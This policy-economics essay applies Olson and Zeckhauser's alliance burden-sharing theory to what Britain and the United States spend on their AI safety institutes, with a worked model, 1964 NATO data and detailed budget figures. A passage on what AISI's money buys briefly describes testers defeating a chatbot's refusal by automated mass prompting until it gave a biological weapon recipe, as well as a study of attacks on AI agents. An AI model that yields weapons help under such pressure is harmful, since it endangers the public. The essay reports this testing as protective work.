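# What states spend on AI safety institutes and international risk assessments, compared with their AI capacity

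## The prediction that large states pay more than their share

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in autumn 2023, and an international network of these bodies now has ten members, including the European Union. Governments have also begun to pay for shared scientific assessments of AI risk, chiefly the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations.

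States spend little on AI safety institutes and international risk assessments compared with most public budgets. Britain spends several times as much on its institute as the United States does, although the American economy, computing capacity and AI industry are far larger. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) predicts the opposite. It explains why the United States paid so much for the defence of NATO and the smaller allies so little, and concludes that in any group of states with a common interest, the larger members will tend to pay a disproportionate share of the costs.

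### The first institutes and what they produce

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, promised that a new institute would "advance the world's knowledge of AI safety" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). A week later governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. On its second day Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside the government, into the AI Safety Institute, to test new models before and after release (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). During the summit the US Department of Commerce announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set up an American counterpart (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American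 one became CAISI and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The ministerial statement *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023) lists a shared ambition to invest in public-sector AI capability among the outcomes of the Bletchley summit. The governments set no quotas, so each decides for itself what to pay, which is the situation Olson and Zeckhauser analysed.

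Olson and Zeckhauser's analysis applies only if states can free-ride, meaning that they can enjoy what the institutes produce while leaving others to pay for it. A public good benefits everyone in a group, whoever paid for it, and sharing does not use it up. Olson and Zeckhauser counted a good as public if either nobody can practicably shut out the members who did not pay, or extending it to one more member costs little or nothing.

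Much of what an institute learns fits the definition. If AISI finds that a certain kind of prompt defeats a model's safeguards and the developer repairs them, users in Brazil gain as much as users in Britain. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), promised to make its work "available to the world". Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, distinguish this knowledge from the inputs used to produce it. Money, specialist staff and compute (the specialised computing capacity used to train and run AI models) are private goods, because one institute's use leaves less for the next and the owner can keep others out. The knowledge tends to spread, even where intellectual property rules delay it. Blomquist and colleagues therefore expect governments and companies to invest too little, because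 they can benefit from others' investments.

However, the institutes make only some of their findings public. In the Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute advises evaluators to withhold datasets with dangerous content about weapons or cyberattacks, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and a large part of any test set that might otherwise leak into the training data of later models. It distinguishes between the general public, trusted bodies such as the governments in the network, and the developers, who may need the full detail to fix a fault. For the trusted bodies, the detailed results are closer to what economists call a club good, which members can share without using it up but can deny to outsiders.

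Secrecy probably takes away less of the public benefit than this suggests. A government outside the club does not learn how the safeguard failed, but its citizens still use the repaired model. The government mainly loses expertise, which matters if it wants to regulate or negotiate. Even without secrecy, some benefits would go only to the country doing the work. NIST (2026) says the American centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Economists call an activity with both public and private benefits a joint product.

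### The model

Olson and Zeckhauser begin with a government that cares only about its own country and divides its income between a common good, in their case defence, and everything else. It treats the amount the other members of the group provide as fixed, and adds to it until one more unit would be worth no more to its own country than it costs. It ignores what that unit would be worth to the other members. Every government reasons in the same way, and the group settles where none of them wants to change its contribution, given what the others contribute.

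At that point the group provides too little. Another unit would be worth more to the members together than it costs, but no single member has a reason to buy it. The larger members also pay a larger share of the cost than they receive of the benefit. In *Collective Action*, Olson (2008) calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small", and economists call it the exploitation hypothesis.

The argument for this prediction uses two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. They have the same tastes and income per head, but Big Atlantis has twice the population and so twice the national income. Suppose they share defence proportionally, with Big Atlantis providing exactly twice as much as Little Atlantis. Both countries benefit from the same total, but Big Atlantis would be willing to pay twice as much for one more unit, because it has twice as many people to benefit and twice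 the income to draw on. The unit costs the same in both countries. So if Little Atlantis is content with the total, Big Atlantis wants more, and if Big Atlantis is content, Little Atlantis would rather cut back. Proportional sharing cannot last, because at least one country always has a reason to move away from it.

The reasoning needs some assumptions, and they fit AI safety unevenly.

The prediction requires the common good to be single and pure, so that a contribution brings the contributor no private benefit. Contributions also have to add up, so that a unit from one member can replace a unit from another. Published research comes fairly close to this. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists avoiding duplicate research among the network's advantages, but states then also have a reason to leave the work to others. Tests that touch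 on national security fit less well. The UK government argued in the founding document that only governments can run them, because they require very sensitive knowledge. A state may also be unwilling to rely on another state's results on such tests.

Olson and Zeckhauser also assume that a unit of the collective good costs the same everywhere, and that members choose independently, without threats or bargains. They do not think realistic differences in cost would overturn the result, since members usually differ far more in what they are willing to pay. They argue that if members did bargain, the small ones would have the advantage. A large ally that threatened to withdraw its contribution would hurt itself most, and it would gain little by bargaining harder, because even a generous contribution from a small ally adds little to the total.

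The prediction that richer states pay more than their share assumes that states have similar tastes for the common good. Olson and Zeckhauser define the "larger" member as the one that places the higher absolute value on that good, and national income is a reasonable proxy for this value only when other things are equal. They acknowledge that a country on an enemy's border may care more about defence than a richer one far away, and will then carry the disproportionate burden. By the same logic, a middle-sized country whose government worries a great deal about AI could be the "larger" member of the group. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. If heavy spending is the evidence that a government values the good highly, no pattern of spending could count against the theory. Testing it requires a measure of size that is not derived from the spending, such as GDP.

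Olson and Zeckhauser also describe two situations in which large members need not pay more than their share. In the first, members want the good so badly that they don't reduce their own effort when an ally gives them some of it. Their example is the Second World War, when Britain kept up its effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength on the allied side grew. In the second, members agree in advance that each will pay a fixed percentage of every additional unit. A small member then pays only its percentage of an extra unit, so it has less reason to stop early.

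### A worked example

Olson and Zeckhauser reasoned with diagrams. A little algebra gives a better idea of how strong the effect is.

Let a state with income Y contribute g to the common good and keep x = Y − g for everything else. The total amount of the good, Q, is the state's own contribution plus the total from all the others, G. Suppose that the state's satisfaction is

a·ln(Q) + (1 − a)·ln(x),

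where ln is the natural logarithm and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the state gives to the common good. A state with these tastes and no partners spends exactly the fraction a of its income on the good. In a group, the others' contributions work like extra income, as Olson and Zeckhauser observed of free defence. The state behaves as if it had Y + G to spend, and wants a total of a(Y + G). It already has G, so it tops up the difference:

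g = aY − (1 − a)G,

or nothing at all if that number is negative.

If a = 0.1, the second term means that a state cuts its own contribution by 0.9 units for every unit the others provide. Two states with incomes of 100 and 20 would contribute 10 and 2 if each acted alone. Together, the richer state still contributes 10. The poorer state wants a total of 3, which is a tenth of its income plus the 10 that the richer state provides. It already has 10, so it contributes nothing. Blomquist and colleagues use Olson's term "privileged group" for cases like this, in which one or more members have enough resources and interest to supply the good whatever the rest do.

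Now suppose the two states have incomes of 100 and 95. Each acting alone, they would contribute 10 and 9.5. Together, their contributions must satisfy g₁ = 10 − 0.9g₂ and g₂ = 9.5 − 0.9g₁. The solution is about 7.6 and 2.6, so the state that is 5% poorer contributes roughly a third as much as the other.

This is because both states enjoy the same amount of the good, face the same cost and have the same tastes. They therefore keep the same amount for private spending, here about 92.4, and contribute any income above that level to the common good. A gap of 5 in income thus becomes a gap of 5 in contributions, which is small relative to an income of 100 but large relative to combined contributions of about 10.

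| Incomes | Contributions | Share of own income | Total provided | Best total for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 20 | 10 and 0 | 10% and 0% | 10 | 12 |
| 100 and 90 | 10 and 0 | 10% and 0% | 10 | 19 |
| 100 and 95 | 7.6 and 2.6 | 7.6% and 2.8% | 10.3 | 19.5 |
| 100 and 100 | 5.3 and 5.3 | 5.3% and 5.3% | 10.5 | 20 |

The last column gives the amount at which the two states' combined benefit from one more unit would equal its cost. When the states are nearly equal, they end up with little more than half that amount.

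In this example the poorer state stops contributing once its income falls to 90, which is (1 − a) times the richer state's income. The smaller the weight a, the closer a state's income must be to the highest for it to contribute at all. At a = 0.001, a state with 99.9% of the top income already pays nothing. An AI safety institute costs a minute fraction of national income, so a literal reading of the model would have the United States paying for all AI safety testing and every other state paying for none. The model should not be read that literally, and the NATO figures from the 1960s show a much milder pattern. The example does establish that larger states pay more than their share, and that this effect can be large without any bad faith by smaller states.

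The prediction also depends heavily on the assumption that states have similar tastes. Suppose the state with an income of 20 puts a weight of 0.5 on the common good, while the state with an income of 100 stays at 0.1. Each would contribute 10 if it were alone. Together, the poorer state contributes about 9.1 and the richer one about 1.8.

### The test on NATO spending in 1964

Olson and Zeckhauser argued that, if the theory is right, the larger members of an alliance should on average devote a larger percentage of their national income to defence. They tested this on 14 NATO countries in 1964. They left out Iceland, which ranked last in both national income and the percentage of it spent on defence, and so would have strengthened the result. The final column of the table gives the burden ratio, which is a state's share of the group's spending divided by its share of the group's income. A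 value above 1 means that the state pays more than its share. The ratios are calculated from the published figures for gross national product (GNP) and defence.

| Country | GNP, billion dollars | Defence, % of GNP | Rank by GNP | Rank by defence % | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.18 |
| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 | 2 | 6 | 0.72 |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3 | 3 | 0.92 |
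| France | 73.4 | 6.7 | 4 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1 | 5 | 10 | 0.54 |
| Canada | 38.1 | 4.4 | 6 | 8 | 0.58 |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9 | 7 | 7 | 0.64 |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7 | 8 | 12 | 0.48 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 | 9 | 13 | 0.43 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8 | 10 | 5 | 0.76 |
| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9 | 11 | 11 | 0.51 |
| Greece | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12 | 9 | 0.55 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 | 13 | 2 | 1.01 |
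| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 | 14 | 14 | 0.22 |

They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the countries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.490, statistically significant at the 5% level. A different set of data for 1960 gave 0.635. Because the larger allies were often richer, they also considered whether income per head, rather than size, might explain the pattern. Kendall's rank correlation, a second measure, was 0.384 before adjusting for income per head and 0.445 after, so income per head does not explain the pattern.

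Some countries did not fit the prediction. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest defence share, which lecture slides from the University of Warwick attribute to its colonial wars. Turkey, which shared a border with the Soviet Union, ranked tenth by income but fifth by defence share. Germany and Italy spent less than expected for their size.

With only 14 countries, a single country can change the correlation considerably. Removing Portugal raises it to about 0.73, while removing the United States lowers it to about 0.36, too low to be significant in so small a sample. The finding therefore largely reflects the difference between the United States and the other members. It is also based on total defence budgets, and European governments later objected that much American military spending served purposes outside Europe.

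The United States had 60% of the group's income and paid about 71% of its defence spending, which gives a burden ratio of 1.18. This is closer to a proportional share, a ratio of 1, than Denmark's 0.43, but a state with 60% of the income cannot have a ratio above 1.67 even if it pays for everything. Because the ratio has little room to rise for very large states, free-riding is easier to see in the low ratios of small ones.

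Olson and Zeckhauser also tested the idea on the United Nations and foreign aid. Among 97 UN members in 1961, larger economies tended to come closer to paying their assessed quotas in full, or to exceed them (correlation 0.404). For foreign aid, the correlation was strong in data for 1960 (0.770) but weaker and just short of significance in another set for 1962 (0.439). They suspected that donors' private interests in former colonies obscured the pattern.

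The most telling comparison came from NATO's shared depots and pipelines, which the allies paid for in fixed, negotiated percentages. The correlation between national income and the percentage of income paid was −0.538, so the smaller members made the larger relative effort. Part of the reason may be that the host countries, mostly small, kept the facilities. Still, the same allies in the same period split another bill in the opposite way, under a different payment rule. For AI, this suggests separating voluntary national spending from assessed UN contributions, which are compulsory and set by a formula based mainly on national income.

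The hypothesis has persisted, although *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2016) notes "empirical exceptions", including NATO's own later record.

### Shares of income and absolute sums

The exploitation hypothesis is that larger countries will pay a larger share of their income, so a country with five times the income of another will pay more than five times as much. A weaker claim is that the larger country will pay more money. If it pays only twice as much, the weaker claim is true but the hypothesis is false, because the smaller country is paying a larger share of its income.

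The weaker claim, that larger states spend more in absolute terms, hardly needs a theory. It would hold if every government spent the same fraction of its income, or if large governments merely had larger budgets for everything. Its failure is therefore more informative. A smaller state that spent a slightly higher share of its income would be a familiar kind of exception, like Portugal. But Britain spends several times as much as the United States in absolute terms, which contradicts both claims.

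### What counts as spending

Olson and Zeckhauser could take their figures for 1964 from a single yearbook of military budgets. AI safety has no such yearbook, and governments give funding figures for their institutes at several stages. A request is what a government or agency asks the legislature to provide. An authorisation permits a programme and may set a ceiling on its cost, but it releases no money. An appropriation is money the legislature has granted for a year. Actual spending is what the body has paid out by the end of that year, which can be less than the appropriation. Actual spending is the best measure of a contribution, and an appropriation can be used until the accounts are published. Requests, ceilings and announcements are evidence of what a government intends.

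The British founding document shows why the stages matter. In it, the UK government announced that it would continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The document also said Britain was providing more funding for AI safety than any other country, citing an "initial £100 million investment" without saying how many years it covered. Comparing such a sum with a one-year American appropriation exaggerates the gap. A multi-year total first has to be converted to an annual figure, by simple division if the government has not published a yearly breakdown.

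The next problem is which bodies to include. The natural starting list is the membership of the institutes' network. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The bodies that represent them differ in kind. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, finds that the British, American and Japanese institutes are the most alike. They are technical government bodies that concentrate on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. The EU's member is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that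 the Office can demand information from companies and impose sanctions. Only its safety unit does work like the AI Security Institute's, so the unit's cost is the right figure for a comparison, and the whole Office's budget is at most an upper limit.

The same principle settles most other cases. Grants that an institute gives to outside researchers count, because they fund the same kind of knowledge that its own staff produce. General AI research, industry subsidies and the enforcement of AI law are excluded. Computing capacity is harder to classify. According to the UK government, AISI received priority access to Britain's AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of supercomputers. That access is valuable, but the machines also serve other researchers and are funded from another budget, so it should be reported alongside the institute's spending and left out of the total.

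Some costs could also be counted twice. The Bletchley governments commissioned a scientific report, now the International AI Safety Report, and Britain placed the report's secretariat inside its own institute. If the institute's budget already covers that work, adding it as a separate British contribution would overstate British spending.

A state's burden ratio also depends on which states are in the group. China is not a member of the network. Adding its GDP to the group's income, without a comparable institute budget to add to the group's spending, makes every other state look more generous.

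## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute

The British government budgeted £69 million for AISI in the financial year that ended in March 2026 and £60 million for the following year. At the exchange rate given in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), these are about $92 million and $80 million. Ministers and newspapers more often quote larger sums, such as £100 million, £240 million or £360 million, but these are not annual budgets. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million. How much this adds to the annual budget depends on how many years it covers.

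### The annual budgets

The initial £100 million for the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and the promise to maintain its 2024–25 funding don't show what the institute cost in its first two years. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), recorded no research spending by AISI in 2024–25 in its *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a budget document for Parliament. DSIT explained that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26", but the institute opened in 2023. DSIT probably gave AISI its own line in the research budget only in April 2025 and paid for it from a broader line before then.

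The figures are clearer from 2025–26 onwards.

| Financial year (April to March) | AISI budget | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66 million | First allocation |
| 2025–26 | £69 million | Final budget |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | Allocation, before any of the October 2026 money |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | Plan, before any of the October 2026 money |

The figures from 2026–27 onward come from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departmental budgets several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for AISI, part of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan. DSIT (2025) later divided the £240 million into £60 million a year for four years, and said the money would "maintain current operations".

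The settlement was in practice a cut, because the £60 million for 2026–27 is 13% below the previous year's final budget. DSIT attributed the fall to the Spending Review. With inflation at 2%, a constant £60 million would also lose about 6% of its purchasing power by 2029–30. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that it has £66 million per financial year, which matches the first allocation for 2025–26 but is more than the £60 million planned for each later year.

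Parliament approves a few large spending totals for DSIT, and the department decides how much of them AISI gets, so none of these figures is an appropriation in the strict sense. DSIT describes its research figures as a guide that will not necessarily match final spending.

Actual spending is harder to establish. The expenditure overview in DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) divides the department's £15.5 billion of spending among broad policy areas and separate public bodies. AISI is a directorate inside the department, so its costs are included in one of the broad areas. Its final budget of £69 million is a reasonable substitute, but actual spending could be quite different. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which DSIT also funds, spent £152 million in the same year, about a sixth less than its final research budget of £183.7 million.

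Future comparisons may also have to take AISI's spending from a different set of accounts. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that, under the new Burnham government, AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In October AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT.

### How much the extra £120 million adds each year

HM Treasury promised "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, but did not say how many years the money would cover. Koopman (2026) reported the same sum in *Budget 2026* on Budget day, 28 October, also without giving a period.

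Another item in the package gives a clue to how long AISI's funding is meant to last. The Treasury promised £10 million per year for work on how AI will change jobs and industry, while Reuters listed £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. If these are the same item, the money covers a little over two years, perhaps the rest of 2026–27 and the two years after it. AISI's funding could cover a longer period, because the 2025 Spending Review set day-to-day budgets only up to 2028–29 but set capital budgets, which include research, up to 2029–30.

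The table shows what AISI would receive each year if the government spread the £120 million evenly and added it to the planned £60 million.

| Years covered | Extra per year | Total annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30 million | £90 million |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40 million | £100 million |
| 2027–28 to 2028–29 | £60 million | £120 million |

Three years seems the most natural assumption because it matches the full years left in the existing settlement. That would give AISI about £100 million (roughly $134 million) a year. Even the lowest figure in the table is well above the £69 million of 2025–26. The later years are less certain than the next one or two because HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a future spending review, which could change the plans. Until the government publishes a yearly breakdown, £60 million is the safest figure for 2026–27, and £90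 million to £120 million is a reasonable range for the years that follow.

### Where the £360 million comes from

In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the government's backing for AISI at £360 million, without breaking the figure down. The £240 million settlement and the extra £120 million also add up to £360 million, but the government announced the extra money five months after the article appeared.

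The £360 million is most likely six years at £60 million, from 2024–25 to 2029–30. The original £100 million plus the £240 million settlement comes close, at £340 million, but leaves out 2025–26. Adding the £66 million for that year brings the total to £406 million, so this explanation works only if the government spent part of the original £100 million in 2025–26 or never spent that part.

Under either explanation, the £360 million covers at least six years, and two-thirds of it was for years that had just begun or had not yet started when the article appeared. The New York Times compared this multi-year total with the roughly $10 million that the American centre was due to receive in a single year, which makes the gap look several times larger than it is.

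If the extra £120 million announced in October falls entirely within the settlement period, AISI's planned funding from April 2026 to March 2030 will also be £360 million. This total is easy to confuse with the older one, but it covers four years and excludes everything the government spent before April 2026.

### What the money buys

AISI's largest asset is its staff, which includes more than 100 technical specialists and teams for policy, operations and strategy. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

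The New York Times reported that employees other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many gave up far larger pay packages at AI companies. Paying a hundred people that maximum would cost £14.5 million before pensions and payroll taxes, about a quarter of a £60 million budget. Most of the budget must therefore go to other things, presumably including the remaining staff, contractors, computing and grants. Because the institute pays less than AI companies, its budget understates what the same expertise would cost at market rates.

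The specialists' main work is testing models. DSIT reported in July 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. In some tests, the specialists try to defeat a model's safeguards. In one that The New York Times watched, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of a biological weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

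Other tests measure what a model can do. One is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. A government can use such results to judge how urgent a threat is, even when there is no particular fault to repair.

Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that AISI had run the largest study to date of attacks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The study identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in sectors such as finance, healthcare and customer support. In another study, AISI compared models that anyone can download with the best closed models. On cyber tasks, two recent downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been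 six to ten months through most of 2025.

Some of the budget pays for research outside the institute. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* covered an early programme, announced in May 2024. In a later scheme, DSIT (2025) invited applications from researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world, and gave priority to work that would not happen without the grant. AISI puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, but it also says it can "mobilize" this amount, so some of it may be partners' money. The total covers more than one year and should not be added to the annual budget.

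AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use free of charge. A government or university that adopts it saves the cost of building its own. AISI keeps much of its other research private or shares it only with selected agencies and companies.

### Support outside the budget

AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public supercomputing, up from £300 million when the institute opened. This includes a programme to build a more powerful machine. The £1.5 billion does not measure how much computing time AISI uses.

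That computing time could still be worth a lot compared with AISI's cash budget. If, for illustration, AISI used a tenth of this capacity and the machines lasted five years, its share would be worth £30 million a year, half its planned annual budget. A country whose institute has to rent computing time commercially would record the cost in the institute's budget, while Britain would record most of it under spending on supercomputers.

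Frontier developers also support AISI by letting it examine models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which it withheld from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only non-American government organisation with access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. Anthropic was free to refuse this access, so funding alone would not have secured it.

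Accounts differ on how much developers disclose to AISI. The institute describes "privileged access to their development approaches", whereas The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train and create the leading models. Both could be accurate if the companies explain their safety measures but keep their training methods secret.

### The rest of the October 2026 package

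AISI's £120 million was part of a larger set of announcements. Reuters put the package of 24 October at around £600 million, and Koopman put the Budget-day total at more than £700 million. Both totals include money for AI companies and other economic projects. The main security items are below.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (£100 million), plus surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million) |
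| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI to improve cyber defences |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI systems that escape their intended controls |
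| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools and local authorities |

These items add up to £479 million, a quarter of which goes to AISI. Most of the other items use AI to defend against attacks or disease, or improve security in general. They may make Britain safer from AI, but they fall outside a comparison of safety institutes.

The National Agentic Security Unit is harder to classify. It will monitor AI agents and respond to incidents, and it may need much of the same expertise as AISI. But it will deal with systems already in use, and the government funds it separately. If another country's safety institute also had that role, it would be fairer to compare that institute with AISI and the unit combined.

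OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for free use of their AI models. These are company donations to a different body, so they are not state spending on AISI. Their cash value is uncertain because £200 million is a maximum and, if the companies value the credits at normal prices, providing them will probably cost less than that.

### The reasons ministers gave

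Rishi Sunak traced the institute's origins to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled that the speed of AI's development had surprised even them, and that they expected serious consequences for government, jobs and national security. He told The New York Times that companies could not be left to judge their own products.

His Labour successors put more weight on security. In February 2025 Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that changing "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name better reflected its focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and said the new focus would protect citizens of Britain and its allies, according to Government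 Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. FutureScot reported that in April 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, warned that AI was finding vulnerabilities faster than people could fix them, and cited AISI's work with Anthropic.

Access to frontier developers is a closely related reason. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI can test models early because developers respect it. On this account, spending buys expertise, which persuades companies to cooperate. This is plausible, because a company that submits a model gets a skilled examination of its safeguards in return. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working closely with the institute in a press release that DSIT issued when it renamed AISI.

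Ministers also wanted international standing. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* lists global leadership on AI safety, through the institute, among Britain's advantages. *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, given when she was technology secretary, names AISI as one of the country's world-leading organisations. Some evidence suggests that the institute has brought influence. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that resembled the British approach.

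The last reason was economic growth. In his written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle argued that Britain could not build a large AI industry unless it reduced the risks. In March 2026 Narayan described AISI as helping AI fulfil "its potential for UK growth". The Treasury similarly expected the whole October package to give investors the confidence to build in Britain. The claim about growth is harder to assess than the one about access, because AISI's effect on investment is difficult to separate from that of London's universities and existing AI companies.

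These are all public justifications, and ministers defending a budget have good reason to list every benefit they can. The timing of budget changes is better evidence of what mattered. Ministers cited growth and leadership throughout 2025, but the Spending Review that June planned a slightly smaller budget for AISI, and the new emphasis on security brought no increase either. The large increase came in October 2026, after what Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described as months of growing concern over security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

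This suggests that visible danger did more to raise the budget than hopes of investment or prestige did. But it is only one episode, and the new prime minister and chancellor who had taken over in the meantime might have spent more anyway.

### Criticism of AISI's remit and powers

Much of the criticism concerns AISI's lack of regulatory powers. It cannot require a developer to submit a model, repair a fault or delay a release. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. Feryal Clark replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

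That reply works better for some products than for others. A medical regulator can check a diagnostic tool before hospitals use it, whoever built the underlying model. But the dangers that AISI studies, such as help with a biological weapon, can come from a general-purpose model as soon as the public can use it. No sector regulator is well placed to examine the model before then. AISI can examine it that early, but only if the developer agrees.

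Another MP asked how AISI differed from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Funding two public bodies to do the same research would be wasteful. Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* that AISI's purpose was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop ways of reducing them.

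The new name drew criticism from abroad. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that superficial checks in the name of security could lead to AI systems being declared safe before they were ready. It wanted testing to be independent of industry partnerships. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

The concern about independence has some merit. AISI relies on developers for early access, and a very critical report could make a company less willing to cooperate. Several of its leaders used to work for the companies whose models it tests. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic, but after joining AISI he sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest. But AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which would be surprising if it were trying to please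 developers. Its private findings are harder for outsiders to judge.

Critics are unlikely to object to the institute's cost. The £60 million for 2026–27 is about 0.4% of DSIT's £14 billion research budget for that year.

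## The United States: a small federal centre beside the largest AI industry

Legislators in Washington who criticise the budget of CAISSI, the US AI safety institute, say it is too small. Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The Trump administration has requested about $27 million for fiscal 2027, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year. By early December 2026 Congress had approved neither sum.

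### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the centre inside NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. The Trump administration renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name in autumn 2026, apparently following an executive order. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the order told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

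The centre's stated purpose has also changed. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* justifies it as a way to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure the country's dominance over foreign competitors. The testing it describes is still close to AISI's, since it covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, but NIST also wants the centre to analyse the most advanced Chinese models and their vulnerabilities. This makes CAISI a clear case of a joint product, because users in any country could benefit from learning that a Chinese model has a security flaw, while NIST values the work for what it does for the United States.

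### Up to $10 million a year

The centre's budget stayed the same when its name and purpose changed in 2025. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

| Fiscal year (October to September) | The centre | All AI work at NIST | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10 million | $51 million | Appropriated |
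| 2026 | Up to $10 million | $56 million | Appropriated |
| 2027 | $27 million | $73 million | Requested |

Congress's figure for NIST's AI work in 2026 was $55 million, slightly below the $56 million that NIST lists as enacted. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, gave the $55 million figure in a letter to the House appropriations committee, with $10 million of that for the centre. Sources differ on whether $55 million is a minimum or a maximum. Federal Budget IQ quotes "no less than $55,000,000" from the explanatory statement that accompanied the law, while Americans for Responsible Innovation has elsewhere described it as "up to $55 million". A minimum seems more likely, because NIST's enacted figure is higher.

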